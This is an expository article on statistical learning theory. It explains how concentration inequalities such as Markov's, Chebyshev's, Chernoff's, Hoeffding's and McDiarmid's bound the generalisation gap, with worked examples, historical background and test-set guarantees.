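# Concentration of measure as a basis for generalisation guarantees in statistical learning

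## What does a generalisation guarantee promise?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of prediction from examples. A computer fits a rule to a finite collection of past cases with known answers, and people then apply the rule to new cases. They can measure its error rate on the past cases but cannot know in advance its error rate on the new ones, which is what matters. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that uses the error rate on past cases to bound the error rate on new ones. Almost all such theorems rest on concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that a random quantity, such as an average over a sample, lies far from its mean.

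### Risk, sample and gap

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives a medical example in which each record holds two biological markers and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. A predictor, written h, is any rule that guesses the label from the markers. A loss scores the guess, here 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Other problems use other losses, but much of the theory assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1.

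The records come from a data distribution, a fixed but unknown probability law over pairs of case and answer. A sample of n records is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every record comes from that law and no record influences another. Bach (2020) introduces this strong assumption as classical and "never met in practice" in the lecture notes *Learning theory from first principles*. Records from a hospital that treats whole families, or that replaces its blood analyser halfway through the year, violate it.

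The population risk R(h) is the average loss of h over the data distribution, which for the 0-or-1 loss is the probability of a mistake on a new case. The empirical risk R_emp(h) is the average loss on the n observed records. The generalisation gap is the difference R(h) − R_emp(h).

The gap can be enormous. Bach fits polynomials to 20 points from a quadratic curve with some noise added, and scores them by squared error. The quadratic fit has an error of 0.04 on the training points and 0.07 on fresh ones. A polynomial of degree 15 does better on the training points, at 0.01, and its error on fresh ones is 14,526. (Squared error has no ceiling. With a loss in [0,1] the worst possible gap is 1.)

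A small gap between empirical and population risk does not by itself make a predictor good. A rule that classifies every patient as healthy will have about the same error rate in the sample as in the population, but it will miss every case of the disease. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues make the same point about very simple families of predictors, whose poor results on the training data at least predict their poor results elsewhere. A user wants a small population risk, so a bound on the gap helps only when the empirical risk is also small.

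### The anatomy of a guarantee

In its standard form a guarantee runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + B.

Here delta is a failure probability that the user picks beforehand, and B is a number the user can compute from n, delta and what is known about the predictor or the procedure that found it. B cannot depend on unknown features of the data distribution, because then the user could not compute it.

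Suppose h was fixed before anyone looked at the sample, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05. Then Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives B = 0.0122. If h errs on 8% of the sample, the guarantee is that its population risk is at most about 9.2%. With a sample of one record, the same formula gives B = 1.22. This bound is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 1, and theorists call such bounds vacuous.

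A generalisation guarantee allows for a margin B and a failure probability delta, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives a reason for each. A learner cannot expect to be exactly right, because some cases are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will not contain them. It also cannot expect to be approximately right every time, because a sample may by bad luck be grossly unrepresentative. More data shrinks both B and delta, but no finite amount removes either.

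For a predictor fixed in advance, R(h) is a fixed but unknown number, while R_emp(h) varies from sample to sample. If a hundred hospitals each drew 10,000 records from the same population and computed the bound, on average at least 95 of the bounds would be true, but no hospital could tell from its own data whether its bound was one of the false ones. The 95% therefore describes the method of calculation, not the probability that R(h) lies below 9.2% once the calculation is finished.

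Bach warns that once an algorithm has chosen h from the sample, the risk of h is also random, because another sample would have produced another predictor. The function R is fixed, but the predictor it is applied to depends on the sample.

A generalisation guarantee doesn't cover individual cases or other distributions, though people often assume it does. A predictor that misjudges half of the patients in a subgroup making up 15% of the population, and 2% of everyone else, has a population risk of 9.2%, which greatly understates the risk for a patient in that subgroup. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so a predictor with a sound guarantee in one place may fail in the other without contradicting any theorem. Servedio defends the restriction to one distribution as natural, since an animal that has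 learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find that knowledge worthless in a rain forest.

Within those limits the guarantee is remarkably undemanding. It holds for every data distribution, however strange, provided that the sample is i.i.d. from it.

### Limits and fixed sample sizes

The law of large numbers implies that, for a fixed h, the empirical risk converges to the population risk as n grows, but it gives no bound on the gap between them at any particular n. The central limit theorem describes the fluctuations, which shrink like one over the square root of n and whose distribution approaches the normal curve. Statisticians routinely use that curve to draw error bars at finite n, and the bars are usually accurate.

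Error bars based on the estimated spread of the losses can also be badly wrong. Take a predictor that errs on one case in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000 cases. With probability of about 37%, the sample contains no errors. The estimated risk and the estimated spread are then both zero, so the error bar has no width, and a user who trusted it would conclude that the predictor never fails. Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 0.0122 on the same data, which is valid but more than a hundred times the true risk. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every n and every distribution, including cases far worse than this one. Much of the later work in the field tries to find tighter bounds.

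Bach thinks the distinction matters less than people suppose, as long as the bound shows explicitly how the error depends on the parameters of the problem. That seems right for comparing algorithms, but someone who needs a numerical guarantee for one particular predictor, with one sample of known size, needs the finite-sample version.

### On average, or with high probability

Guarantees also differ in how they account for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Some bound only the average risk over all possible samples, so they have no delta. Others, like the standard form above, hold with probability at least 1 − delta.

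A learning algorithm whose population risk averages 0.01 over samples may still produce a predictor with a risk of 0.2 on one sample in twenty and a perfect one on the rest. This matters to someone who trains once, on the only data available. A high-probability bound on the risk also bounds its average. If the risk is at most r with probability 1 − delta, and losses never exceed 1, then the average risk is at most r + delta.

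A bound that depends on delta through its logarithm can remain useful at very high confidence. In the example above, cutting delta from 0.05 to one in a million raises B only from 0.0122 to 0.0263. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reserve the term "high-probability" for bounds with this logarithmic dependence. A bound whose margin grows in proportion to 1/delta also holds with probability 1 − delta, but it becomes useless long before delta reaches one in a million.

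When the training algorithm makes random choices, as most modern ones do, guarantees also differ in whether they bound the risk averaged over those choices for the given sample or the risk of the single predictor the algorithm returned. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) describes bounds on the average over samples as the easiest to obtain and bounds for a single returned predictor as the hardest.

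### Concentration of measure

These guarantees work because a quantity that depends on many independent variables, but only slightly on each, is nearly constant. For example, the average of 10,000 fair coin flips lies between 0.49 and 0.51 about 95% of the time. Each flip can move the average by only one part in 10,000, so a large deviation requires a large excess of heads or tails, which is unlikely when the flips are independent. Both independence and small individual influence are needed. If the 10,000 results were copies of one flip, the average would always be 0 or 1, and if one flip carried half the total weight, the average would depend heavily on that flip. The empirical risk of a fixed predictor meets both conditions, since the records are independent and replacing one changes the risk by at most 1/n. Other functions of the sample are also nearly constant if no single variable can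 change them much.

Concentration of measure has origins in both geometry and probability. Around 1950, Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt independently proved that among all regions of a given size on a sphere, a round cap grows least when enlarged by a fixed distance. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, show that if a region covers at least half the surface of a sphere of radius one in n dimensions, the part of the sphere farther than t from that region makes up at most exp(−(n − 1)t²/2) of the whole. In 10,000 dimensions, with t = 0.05, that is less than four millionths. Vitali Milman recognised in the early 1970s that this was a general phenomenon, and used it for a new proof that high-dimensional convex bodies have nearly spherical cross-sections. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, credit Milman with making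 it a subject of study in its own right.

The probabilistic line concerned sums of independent variables. Sergei Bernstein and Herman Chernoff had already found exponentially small bounds on the probability of large deviations when Wassily Hoeffding published, in 1963, the inequality that became a standard tool in learning theory. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), Michel Talagrand was the first to improve on Hoeffding's results, in 1995. Hoeffding had also remarked that his argument does not need a plain sum, and Boucheron and colleagues note that it took some time for anyone to realise how useful this was. Talagrand brought the two lines together in the 1990s. *A new look at independence* (Talagrand, 1996) presents concentration in product spaces, the natural setting for many independent variables, as a far-reaching generalisation of the older inequalities for sums.

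The connection to learning came from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked in Moscow. In their three-page note of 1968, they already described a uniform law of large numbers as necessary for building learning algorithms, and Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, sees in it the "true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory". The full paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, starts from the fact that Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, covers one event at a time, whereas many applications require judging a whole class of events from the same sample. It then bounds, at finite sample size, the chance that at least one event in the class has a frequency far from its probability.

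Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the question from computer science and also required that learning finish in a reasonable number of steps. The paper illustrates the statistical side with an urn that holds a vast number of marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample whose types account for at least 99% of the marbles in the urn. Valiant's bound shows that 2,921 draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions. The bound allows both kinds of slack, since up to 1% of the marbles may go unrepresented and there is a 1% chance of failure. The framework that grew out of the paper, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is named after them.

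### The fixed predictor and the learned one

The example with B = 0.0122 depends on the predictor being chosen before the sample is drawn. Each predictor has a set of unlucky samples on which it looks much better than it is, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps the probability of that set below delta. But the set differs between predictors, and a learning algorithm receives the sample first and then searches, often through millions of candidates, for a predictor with low empirical risk. The search may select a candidate because it is good or because the sample is one of its unlucky ones.

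In the lecture notes *Concentration*, Wong (2023) compares the learned predictor with the best one available by splitting the difference in their risks into parts. The part that involves the best predictor is easy because that predictor does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk is an average of independent losses and concentrates around its population risk. The difficulty is in the part that involves the learned predictor. Every record helped to choose that predictor, so its losses on those records are not independent draws whose mean is its population risk, and the margin of 0.0122 does not apply to them.

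## How do moments bound the distance between a sample average and its mean?

The margin of 0.0122 for a predictor chosen in advance follows from a few elementary inequalities. Let L_1, ..., L_n be the losses of a fixed predictor h on the n records. These losses are independent, lie in [0,1] and have mean R(h), and their average is R_emp(h). Let D = R_emp(h) − R(h), which is the generalisation gap with its sign reversed. Only a large negative D can undermine a guarantee, because it makes the predictor look better than it is. P stands for probability and E for an average over the draw of the sample, so E[D] = 0.

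### Markov and Chebyshev

Markov's inequality concerns any random quantity Y that is never negative. For every t > 0,

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t.

Markov's inequality, P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t for nonnegative Y and t > 0, follows from replacing Y with t when Y ≥ t and with 0 otherwise. The replacement never exceeds Y, so its mean, t · P(Y ≥ t), is at most E[Y]. For example, if the mean income in a town is 30,000 and no income is negative, at most a tenth of the residents can earn 300,000 or more. The bound is reached when a tenth earn exactly 300,000 and everyone else earns nothing, so it cannot be improved using the mean alone.

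Applied directly to the empirical risk, Markov's inequality is nearly useless. If h has a population risk of 8%, the inequality limits the probability of seeing 16% errors in the sample to one half, and the answer is the same for ten records as for ten million. The remedy is to transform Y first. If phi is an increasing function with positive values, then Y ≥ t implies phi(Y) ≥ phi(t), and so

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[phi(Y)]/phi(t).

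Chebyshev's inequality takes |D| for Y and the square for phi, which gives P(|D| ≥ t) ≤ E[D²]/t². The numerator is the variance of the average, and here n finally enters. Let X_i = L_i − R(h) be the centred losses, with variance sigma². The square of their sum expands into n² products. A product of two different centred losses averages zero, because the two are independent and each has mean zero. That leaves n squares with average sigma² each. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so E[D²] = sigma²/n and

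P(|D| ≥ t) ≤ sigma²/(n t²).

The variance sigma² is unknown, but it is at most 1/4 because a number in [0,1] is never more than 1/2 from the midpoint. With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, Chebyshev's margin is therefore 0.0224, a little under twice Hoeffding's. At a delta of one in a million, Chebyshev's margin is 5, which is vacuous for values in [0,1], while Hoeffding's is 0.0263.

The bound declines only as 1/n because the proof uses independence only between pairs of records. For data that are only pairwise independent, the bound can be almost exact. Suppose we flip ten fair coins and, for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of coins, record 1 if the set shows an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise. Any two of these 1,023 bits are independent. All of them are 0 when all ten coins land tails, so their average misses its mean by 1/2 with probability 1/1,024. Chebyshev's bound for that event is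 1/1,023. A better bound has to use independence among larger groups of records.

### Higher powers

Taking phi to be the p-th power gives P(|D| ≥ t) ≤ E[|D|^p]/t^p for any p > 0. Musco (2024), in *COMPSCI 514*, a course on algorithms for data science, compares such bounds on the probability of getting 70 or more heads in 100 fair coin flips, which can be calculated exactly. The number of heads has mean 50 and variance 25, so Chebyshev's bound is 25/20² = 0.0625. The true probability is 0.000039.

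The fourth-moment bound uses the average of (heads − 50)⁴, which expands into 100⁴ products of four centred coins. A product has a nonzero average only if each coin in it appears an even number of times. There are 100 products in which one coin appears four times and 3 · 100 · 99 = 29,700 in which two coins appear twice each. Each contributes 1/16, for a total of 1,862.5. Dividing by 20⁴ gives a bound of 0.0116, less than a fifth of Chebyshev's. For n losses, the products with two pairs again contribute most of the total, and the bound on P(|D| ≥ t) falls like 1/n² rather than 1/n as in Chebyshev's.

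Musco notes that using higher powers keeps improving the bound, up to a point. For the coins, the sixth power gives a bound of 0.0036, the eighth 0.0015 and the sixteenth 0.00039, but the eighteenth gives a very slightly worse bound than the sixteenth. In a high power, most surviving products consist of coins in pairs, and the number of ways to pair up p factors is (p − 1)(p − 3)···1. Going from p to p + 2 therefore multiplies the numerator by about 25(p + 1) and the denominator by 20² = 400, which lowers the bound as long as p + 1 is below 16.

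The right power therefore depends on how far from the mean the deviation is. High moments are very informative about large deviations. *Moments determine the tail of a distribution but not much else* (2000) shows that a finite list of moments constrains the centre of a distribution very little and its tail much more tightly.

### Chernoff's method

The trouble with the sixteenth moment is the bookkeeping, since the expansion has 10³² products. An exponential function avoids it. Choose some lambda > 0 and take phi(x) = exp(lambda x). Since nD is the sum of the centred losses,

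P(D ≥ t) = P(exp(lambda n D) ≥ exp(lambda n t)) ≤ exp(−lambda n t) · E[exp(lambda n D)].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. With M(lambda) = E[exp(lambda X_1)], the exponential moment of a single centred loss, the right-hand side becomes

(exp(−lambda t) · M(lambda))^n.

The bound holds for every positive lambda, so we can choose the lambda that makes it smallest. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces the central step, exponentiating and then applying Markov's inequality, to Bernstein's work of 1924, before Chernoff's 1952 paper.

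Chernoff also showed that the bound's exponential rate is exactly right. Let m be the smallest value of exp(−lambda t) · M(lambda), so that the bound is m^n. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) states the theorem in a form that implies no smaller base gives a valid bound for large n, since for any u between 0 and m, (m − u)^n eventually becomes negligible compared with the true probability. The bound can still be too large by a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially. For at least 70 heads in 100 fair coin flips, the bound is 0.00027, about seven times the true probability. For a normal variable, Boucheron and colleagues note that Chernoff's bound is always at least twice the true tail probability.

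### Hoeffding's lemma and Hoeffding's inequality

M(lambda) depends on the unknown data distribution, and a guarantee needs a number the user can compute. Hoeffding's lemma supplies one. If X has mean zero and takes values in an interval of length 1, then for every lambda

E[exp(lambda X)] ≤ exp(lambda²/8).

A fair coin with values +1/2 and −1/2 shows where the 8 in the bound exp(lambda²/8) comes from. Its exponential moment is the average of exp(lambda/2) and exp(−lambda/2). The odd terms of the two power series cancel, leaving the sum over j of (lambda²/4)^j/(2j)!. Since (2j)! is at least 2^j · j!, this sum is at most the sum of (lambda²/8)^j/j!, which is exp(lambda²/8).

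For other distributions the proof goes through the logarithm, psi(lambda) = ln E[exp(lambda X)]. At lambda = 0 its value is 0, and its slope there is E[X], which is also 0. Differentiating twice gives

psi''(lambda) = E[X² exp(lambda X)]/M(lambda) − (E[X exp(lambda X)]/M(lambda))².

This expression, psi''(lambda), is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each value x is multiplied by exp(lambda x)/M(lambda). These factors average to 1, so the result is still a probability distribution, and it gives more weight to large values of x when lambda is positive. It lies on the same interval of length 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 by the midpoint argument above. Since psi(0) = 0, psi'(0) = 0 and psi'' never exceeds 1/4, psi(lambda) is at most lambda²/8. Roch (2023), in *Modern Discrete Probability*, calls this reweighting "tilting" and describes it as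 a change of measure, since it lets us answer a question about one distribution by calculating under another.

The rest is a line of calculus. Put the lemma into Chernoff's method:

P(D ≥ t) ≤ exp(−lambda n t + n lambda²/8).

The exponent is a parabola in lambda with its lowest point at lambda = 4t, where it equals −2nt². This is Hoeffding's inequality,

P(D ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The same argument applied to 1 − L_i gives the same bound for P(D ≤ −t), which is the side we need for a guarantee on the population risk. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to delta gives t = sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)), which yields the margin of 0.0122. To cover both sides at once, we add the two failure probabilities using the union bound, which gives 2 exp(−2nt²) and a margin of 0.0136.

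For the coins, t = 0.2 and n = 100, so Hoeffding's bound is exp(−8), or about 0.00034. The table lists it with the other bounds and shows which event each one covers.

| Method | Event | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, on the number of heads | 70 or more heads | 0.714 |
| Chebyshev | 70 or more, or 30 or fewer | 0.0625 |
| Fourth moment | 70 or more, or 30 or fewer | 0.0116 |
| Sixteenth moment | 70 or more, or 30 or fewer | 0.00039 |
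| Hoeffding | 70 or more heads | 0.00034 |
| Chernoff, with the coin's exact exponential moment | 70 or more heads | 0.00027 |
| True probability | 70 or more heads | 0.00004 |
| True probability | 70 or more, or 30 or fewer | 0.00008 |

The moment bounds are two-sided because they use |D|, while the exponential bounds are one-sided. Fair coins are symmetric, so the two-sided bounds can be halved here, and the sixteenth moment then gives a smaller bound than Hoeffding's inequality on the same event. Halving is not valid for a skewed loss. A one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives the bound sigma²/(sigma² + t²) for a variable of variance sigma², but for the coins this only lowers 0.0625 to 0.0588.

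In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a count 20 heads above the mean is four standard deviations away, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a count at least that high by exp(−8). For a predictor that errs half the time, an error rate measured on 10,000 records that is 0.02 below the true rate is also four standard deviations away, and the bound on a gap at least that large in that direction is again exp(−8).

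Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance. It uses the worst case of 1/4 for every loss, whereas the loss of a predictor with an 8% error rate has a variance of 0.074. Bounds that adapt to small variance can be much tighter. *Concentration inequalities using higher moments information* (Light, 2020) sharpens Hoeffding's exponent with a factor computed from the first p moments of each term. The factor is never worse than 1, but it equals 1 for a 0-or-1 loss, because every power of such a loss is the loss itself and so the higher moments all equal the mean.

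### Why use exponential moments when ordinary ones are sharper?

That the sixteenth moment does better than Chernoff's method on the coins is no accident. For any non-negative Y and any t > 0, the best bound E[Y^k]/t^k over the whole numbers k = 0, 1, 2, ... is never worse than the best Chernoff bound. Freedman (2019), in *Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality*, credits this to Philips and Nelson, who published it in 1995. The proof is short. Expand exp(lambda Y) as a power series and take averages:

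E[exp(lambda Y)]/exp(lambda t) = the sum over k of w_k · E[Y^k]/t^k, with w_k = exp(−lambda t)(lambda t)^k/k!.

The weights w_k are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean lambda t, so they are positive and add up to 1. Chernoff's bound is therefore a weighted average of moment bounds and cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. Freedman extends the result from the exponential to every function whose derivatives are all positive.

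The list of powers has to include k = 0, which gives the trivial bound of 1. Boucheron and colleagues set the theorem as an exercise with positive powers only, and that version fails when t is below the mean of Y, because every positive power then gives a bound above 1, while Chernoff's can be arbitrarily close to 1. The failure has no practical effect, since no bound of this kind is informative for such t.

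People use exponential moments, even though the best p-th moment gives a tighter bound, because the exponential moment of a sum of independent variables is a product. For 10,000 independent losses, the product has 10,000 factors, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each one separately. The p-th moment of the same sum has no such formula, and the best p changes with t. The exponential-moment bound is only modestly looser. For the two-sided event in the coin example, the sixteenth moment gives 0.00039 and Chernoff's method gives 0.00053.

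### How the growth of moments fixes the shape of the tail

Ordinary moments come back into their own when the quantity of interest isn't a sum, or when its exponential moment is infinite. The useful object is the p-th root of E[|D|^p], which mathematicians call the L_p norm of D and write ‖D‖_p. It has the same units as D, and it can only grow with p. Markov's inequality for the p-th power says that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

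|D| < delta^(−1/p) · ‖D‖_p.

With p = 2, the factor delta^(−1/p) is 4.5 at delta = 0.05 and 1,000 at delta = one in a million. With p = ln(1/delta), it is e, about 2.72, for every delta. A bound on ‖D‖_p for every p therefore gives a high-probability guarantee whose margin is e times the bound at p = ln(1/delta). For the predictor that errs half the time, with n = 10,000, D is very nearly normal with standard deviation 0.005. At delta = 0.05, p is almost exactly 3, ‖D‖_3 is 0.0058, and the margin is 0.0159, compared with Hoeffding's two-sided 0.0136.

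The growth of ‖D‖_p with p determines how the margin grows with confidence. If ‖D‖_p ≤ K·sqrt(p) for every p ≥ 2, the margin is eK·sqrt(ln(1/delta)) for small delta. This corresponds to a tail bound of exp(−t²/(eK)²), which has the shape of a normal curve. If we only know that ‖D‖_p ≤ Kp, the margin is eK·ln(1/delta) and the tail bound is exp(−t/(eK)), which falls exponentially.

The link runs the other way too, because a moment is an integral over the tail:

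E[|D|^p] = the integral from 0 to infinity of p x^(p−1) P(|D| > x) dx.

A mean-zero variable X is sub-Gaussian with variance factor v if ln E[exp(lambda X)] ≤ v lambda²/2 for every lambda, with equality for a normal variable of variance v. By Hoeffding's lemma, each centred loss is sub-Gaussian with v = 1/4. Variance factors of independent terms add, so D has v = 1/(4n). Boucheron and colleagues show that if each tail of X is at most exp(−x²/(2v)), then E[X^(2q)] ≤ q!(4v)^q for every whole number q ≥ 1, so the corresponding norms grow at most like the square root of the power. Conversely, if E[X^(2q)] ≤ q!·C^q for every q, then X is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 4C. Converting a tail bound to moment bounds and back therefore keeps the sub-Gaussian form but replaces v with 16v, which makes the margin four times as wide.

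The square of a standard normal variable is the usual example of the slower decline. Its p-th moment is 1·3·5···(2p − 1), whose p-th root grows in proportion to p. Roch computes its exponential moment as 1/sqrt(1 − 2 lambda) for lambda < 1/2. The moment is infinite for larger lambda and at 1/2 itself, so the variable is not sub-Gaussian for any variance factor. The squared loss of a regression model with normal errors is of this type.

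For an average of n independent copies, Roch shows that the chance of exceeding the mean by t is at most exp(−nt²/8) when t ≤ 1 and at most exp(−nt/8) when t > 1. The average behaves like a sub-Gaussian variable close to the mean, and only large deviations show the heavier tail. If a tail falls only like a power of t, all moments beyond some order are infinite. The moment order p then cannot grow with ln(1/delta), so the margin still depends on a power of 1/delta.

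### Functions other than averages

Many quantities in learning theory depend on all the records without being averages of independent terms. McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, covers them under one condition. Let f be a function of n independent variables Z_1, ..., Z_n, and suppose that changing the i-th variable alone, whatever the others are, changes the value of f by at most c_i. Then

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c_1² + ... + c_n²)),

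and the same bound holds for P(f − E[f] ≤ −t). The empirical risk of a fixed predictor has c_i = 1/n for every i, so the sum of squares is 1/n and Hoeffding's inequality returns unchanged.

The proof conditions on the variables one at a time. Let F_i be the average of f given the first i variables, so that F_0 = E[f] and F_n = f. Then f − E[f] is the sum of the steps F_i − F_(i−1).

Given the variables already revealed, each step has mean zero, because the forecast already averages over the variables still to come. The forecasts therefore form a martingale. Each step also lies in an interval of length at most c_i. If Z_i changes from one value to another while the later variables stay fixed, f changes by at most c_i. The later variables are independent of Z_i, so their distribution is the same for both values, and the averages of f over them also differ by at most c_i. Without independence,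 learning Z_i could change the distribution of the later variables, and the interval could be longer than c_i.

Hoeffding's lemma, rescaled to an interval of length c_i, now bounds the exponential moment of each step, given the past, by exp(lambda² c_i²/8). We apply this bound to the last step with the first n − 1 variables held fixed, then to the step before it, and so on back to the first. The bounds multiply, as they did for independent losses, to exp(lambda²(c_1² + ... + c_n²)/8). Markov's inequality, with lambda equal to 4t divided by the sum of the c_i², completes the proof. As Hoeffding's remark about sums implied, the steps need not be independent, as long as each has mean zero and bounded range given the past.

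The inequality applies even when f has no known formula. Boucheron and colleagues give the example of packing n objects, with sizes between 0 and 1, into as few bins of capacity 1 as possible. The minimum number of bins is hard to compute, but changing one object changes it by at most one. For 10,000 objects of independent random sizes, this number is therefore within 136 of its mean with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the sizes. *Moment inequalities for functions of independent random variables* (Boucheron, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) develops a general method for extending the ordinary-moment approach to such functions.

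McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far f is likely to be from its mean but doesn't bound the mean itself, which matters a great deal for learning. Let G be the largest value of R(h) − R_emp(h) over a class of predictors. Replacing one record changes every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n. With n = 10,000, G exceeds its mean by more than 0.0122 with probability at most 5%, however many predictors the class contains. But the mean of G is zero for a single predictor and can be close to 1 for a class rich enough to fit any set of answers.

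## What can a held-out test set guarantee?

The inequalities for a fixed predictor also apply to a learned one if the developer withholds some labelled records from training and runs the finished predictor on them once. These test records had no influence on the choice of h, so the losses on them are independent with mean R(h). Below, n is the number of test records and R_emp(h) is the average loss on them.

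A test-set guarantee does not depend on the predictor's internal structure, so a decision tree with five leaves and a neural network with a billion weights receive the same guarantee if they make the same number of errors on the same number of test cases. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes testing as a game in which a learner tries to convince a verifier, who need only know that the learner committed to a classifier before seeing the test examples. The test-set guarantee is the baseline for judging any guarantee computed from training data.

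### Two hundred errors in ten thousand

Suppose h makes 200 errors on 10,000 test cases, so its empirical risk is 2%, and delta is 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 4.24% on R(h), and Hoeffding's gives 3.22%.

Both limits allow for a variance of 1/4, but a right-or-wrong loss with risk R has variance R(1 − R), which is only 0.0196 when R is 2%. If the true risk were 3.22%, the observed 2% would lie almost seven standard deviations below it, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. Hoeffding's inequality shows only that this chance is at most one in twenty. If we replace 1/4 by R(1 − R) in Chebyshev's inequality, the largest R it permits is 2.73%, which is lower than Hoeffding's 3.22%.

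Chernoff's method can use the same information. For a right-or-wrong loss with risk p, the average of exp(−lambda L) is exactly 1 − p + p exp(−lambda), so there is no need for Hoeffding's lemma. The probability that the empirical risk is q or less, for some q below p, is then at most

(exp(lambda q) · (1 − p + p exp(−lambda)))^n.

The best choice is exp(lambda) = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), and it turns the bound into

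P(R_emp(h) ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n · kl(q, p)), where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Here kl(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of two coin flips, one that shows an error with probability q and one with probability p. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio Q/P. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate. The upper limit on the risk is the largest p for which kl(0.02, p) is at most ln(20)/10,000. A numerical search gives 2.36%.

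Hoeffding's inequality follows from this bound, because kl(q, p) is never less than 2(p − q)². For q near p, the divergence is close to (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), which equals 2(p − q)² only when p = 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore almost as tight for a predictor that guesses at random, but much looser for an accurate one. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out that Hoeffding's own paper contains the sharper result. The sharper result also covers every loss in [0,1], because exp(−lambda x) lies below the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1, so a graded loss has an exponential moment no larger than that of a right-or-wrong loss with the same mean.

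For right-or-wrong losses we don't need inequalities, because the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and a computer can sum its probabilities. The resulting limit, which Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934, is the largest error rate p at which 200 or fewer errors would have a probability of at least 5%. In this example it is 2.25%.

Langford calls this bound essentially perfectly tight, and the only slack arises because error counts are whole numbers. Its advantage over Hoeffding's inequality depends on the error rate. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 cases, with a total failure probability of 10%, Hoeffding's inequality puts the risk between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. With 2% errors in 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is five times as wide as the exact one.

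### Where the rest of the gap comes from

The KL form still gives a margin of 0.36 points where the exact calculation gives 0.25, because Chernoff's method leaves out a slower-growing factor. For example, a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5%, but the exponential bound on that probability is 26%.

Talagrand supplied the missing factor in 1995. It is roughly of order one over the distance from the mean, but the theorem contains an absolute constant, and *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) remarks that nobody seems to know its value, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a numerical limit. Bentkus found a version that we can compute. The probability of a large deviation for any sum of independent variables in [0,1] is at most e, about 2.72, times the same probability for a binomial variable with the same mean. For a total loss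 of 200 over 10,000 cases, this gives a limit of 2.31%, whether or not the individual losses are all 0 or 1. No constant below 2 can replace e, so there is little room for improvement.

### When the errors are few

A predictor with risk p makes no errors on n independent test cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). This is below delta if p exceeds ln(1/delta)/n. So if h makes no errors on the test set, its risk is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.03% for 10,000 cases. Hoeffding's bound of 1.22% is about 41 times as high.

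The ratio between the two limits grows with n, since the zero-error limit shrinks like 1/n and Hoeffding's like 1/√n. To certify a risk of at most 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without an error, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million. But the predictor's true risk has to be well below 0.1% for it to have a fair chance of passing. If its true risk is 0.05%, it gets through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time.

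A looser formula in Langford's tutorial shows how one rate gives way to the other:

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt(2 R_emp(h) ln(1/delta)/n) + 2 ln(1/delta)/n.

At delta = 0.05 the last two terms are equal when the test set contains six errors, whatever its size. The 1/n term is larger when there are fewer errors, and the square-root term is larger when there are more. A predictor with a true error rate of 2% will make more than six errors on any large test set, so its margin eventually shrinks at the slow rate of 1/√n, but with a much smaller constant than Hoeffding's. Learning theorists call 1/n a "fast rate".

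### Losses that are not just right or wrong

Many losses take values between 0 and 1, such as the Brier loss of a forecast, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Suppose the average loss over 10,000 test cases is again 0.02, but the individual losses have a standard deviation of only 0.03. The KL form still gives a bound of 2.36%, because it allows for the largest variance possible with that mean, which is the variance of a right-or-wrong loss.

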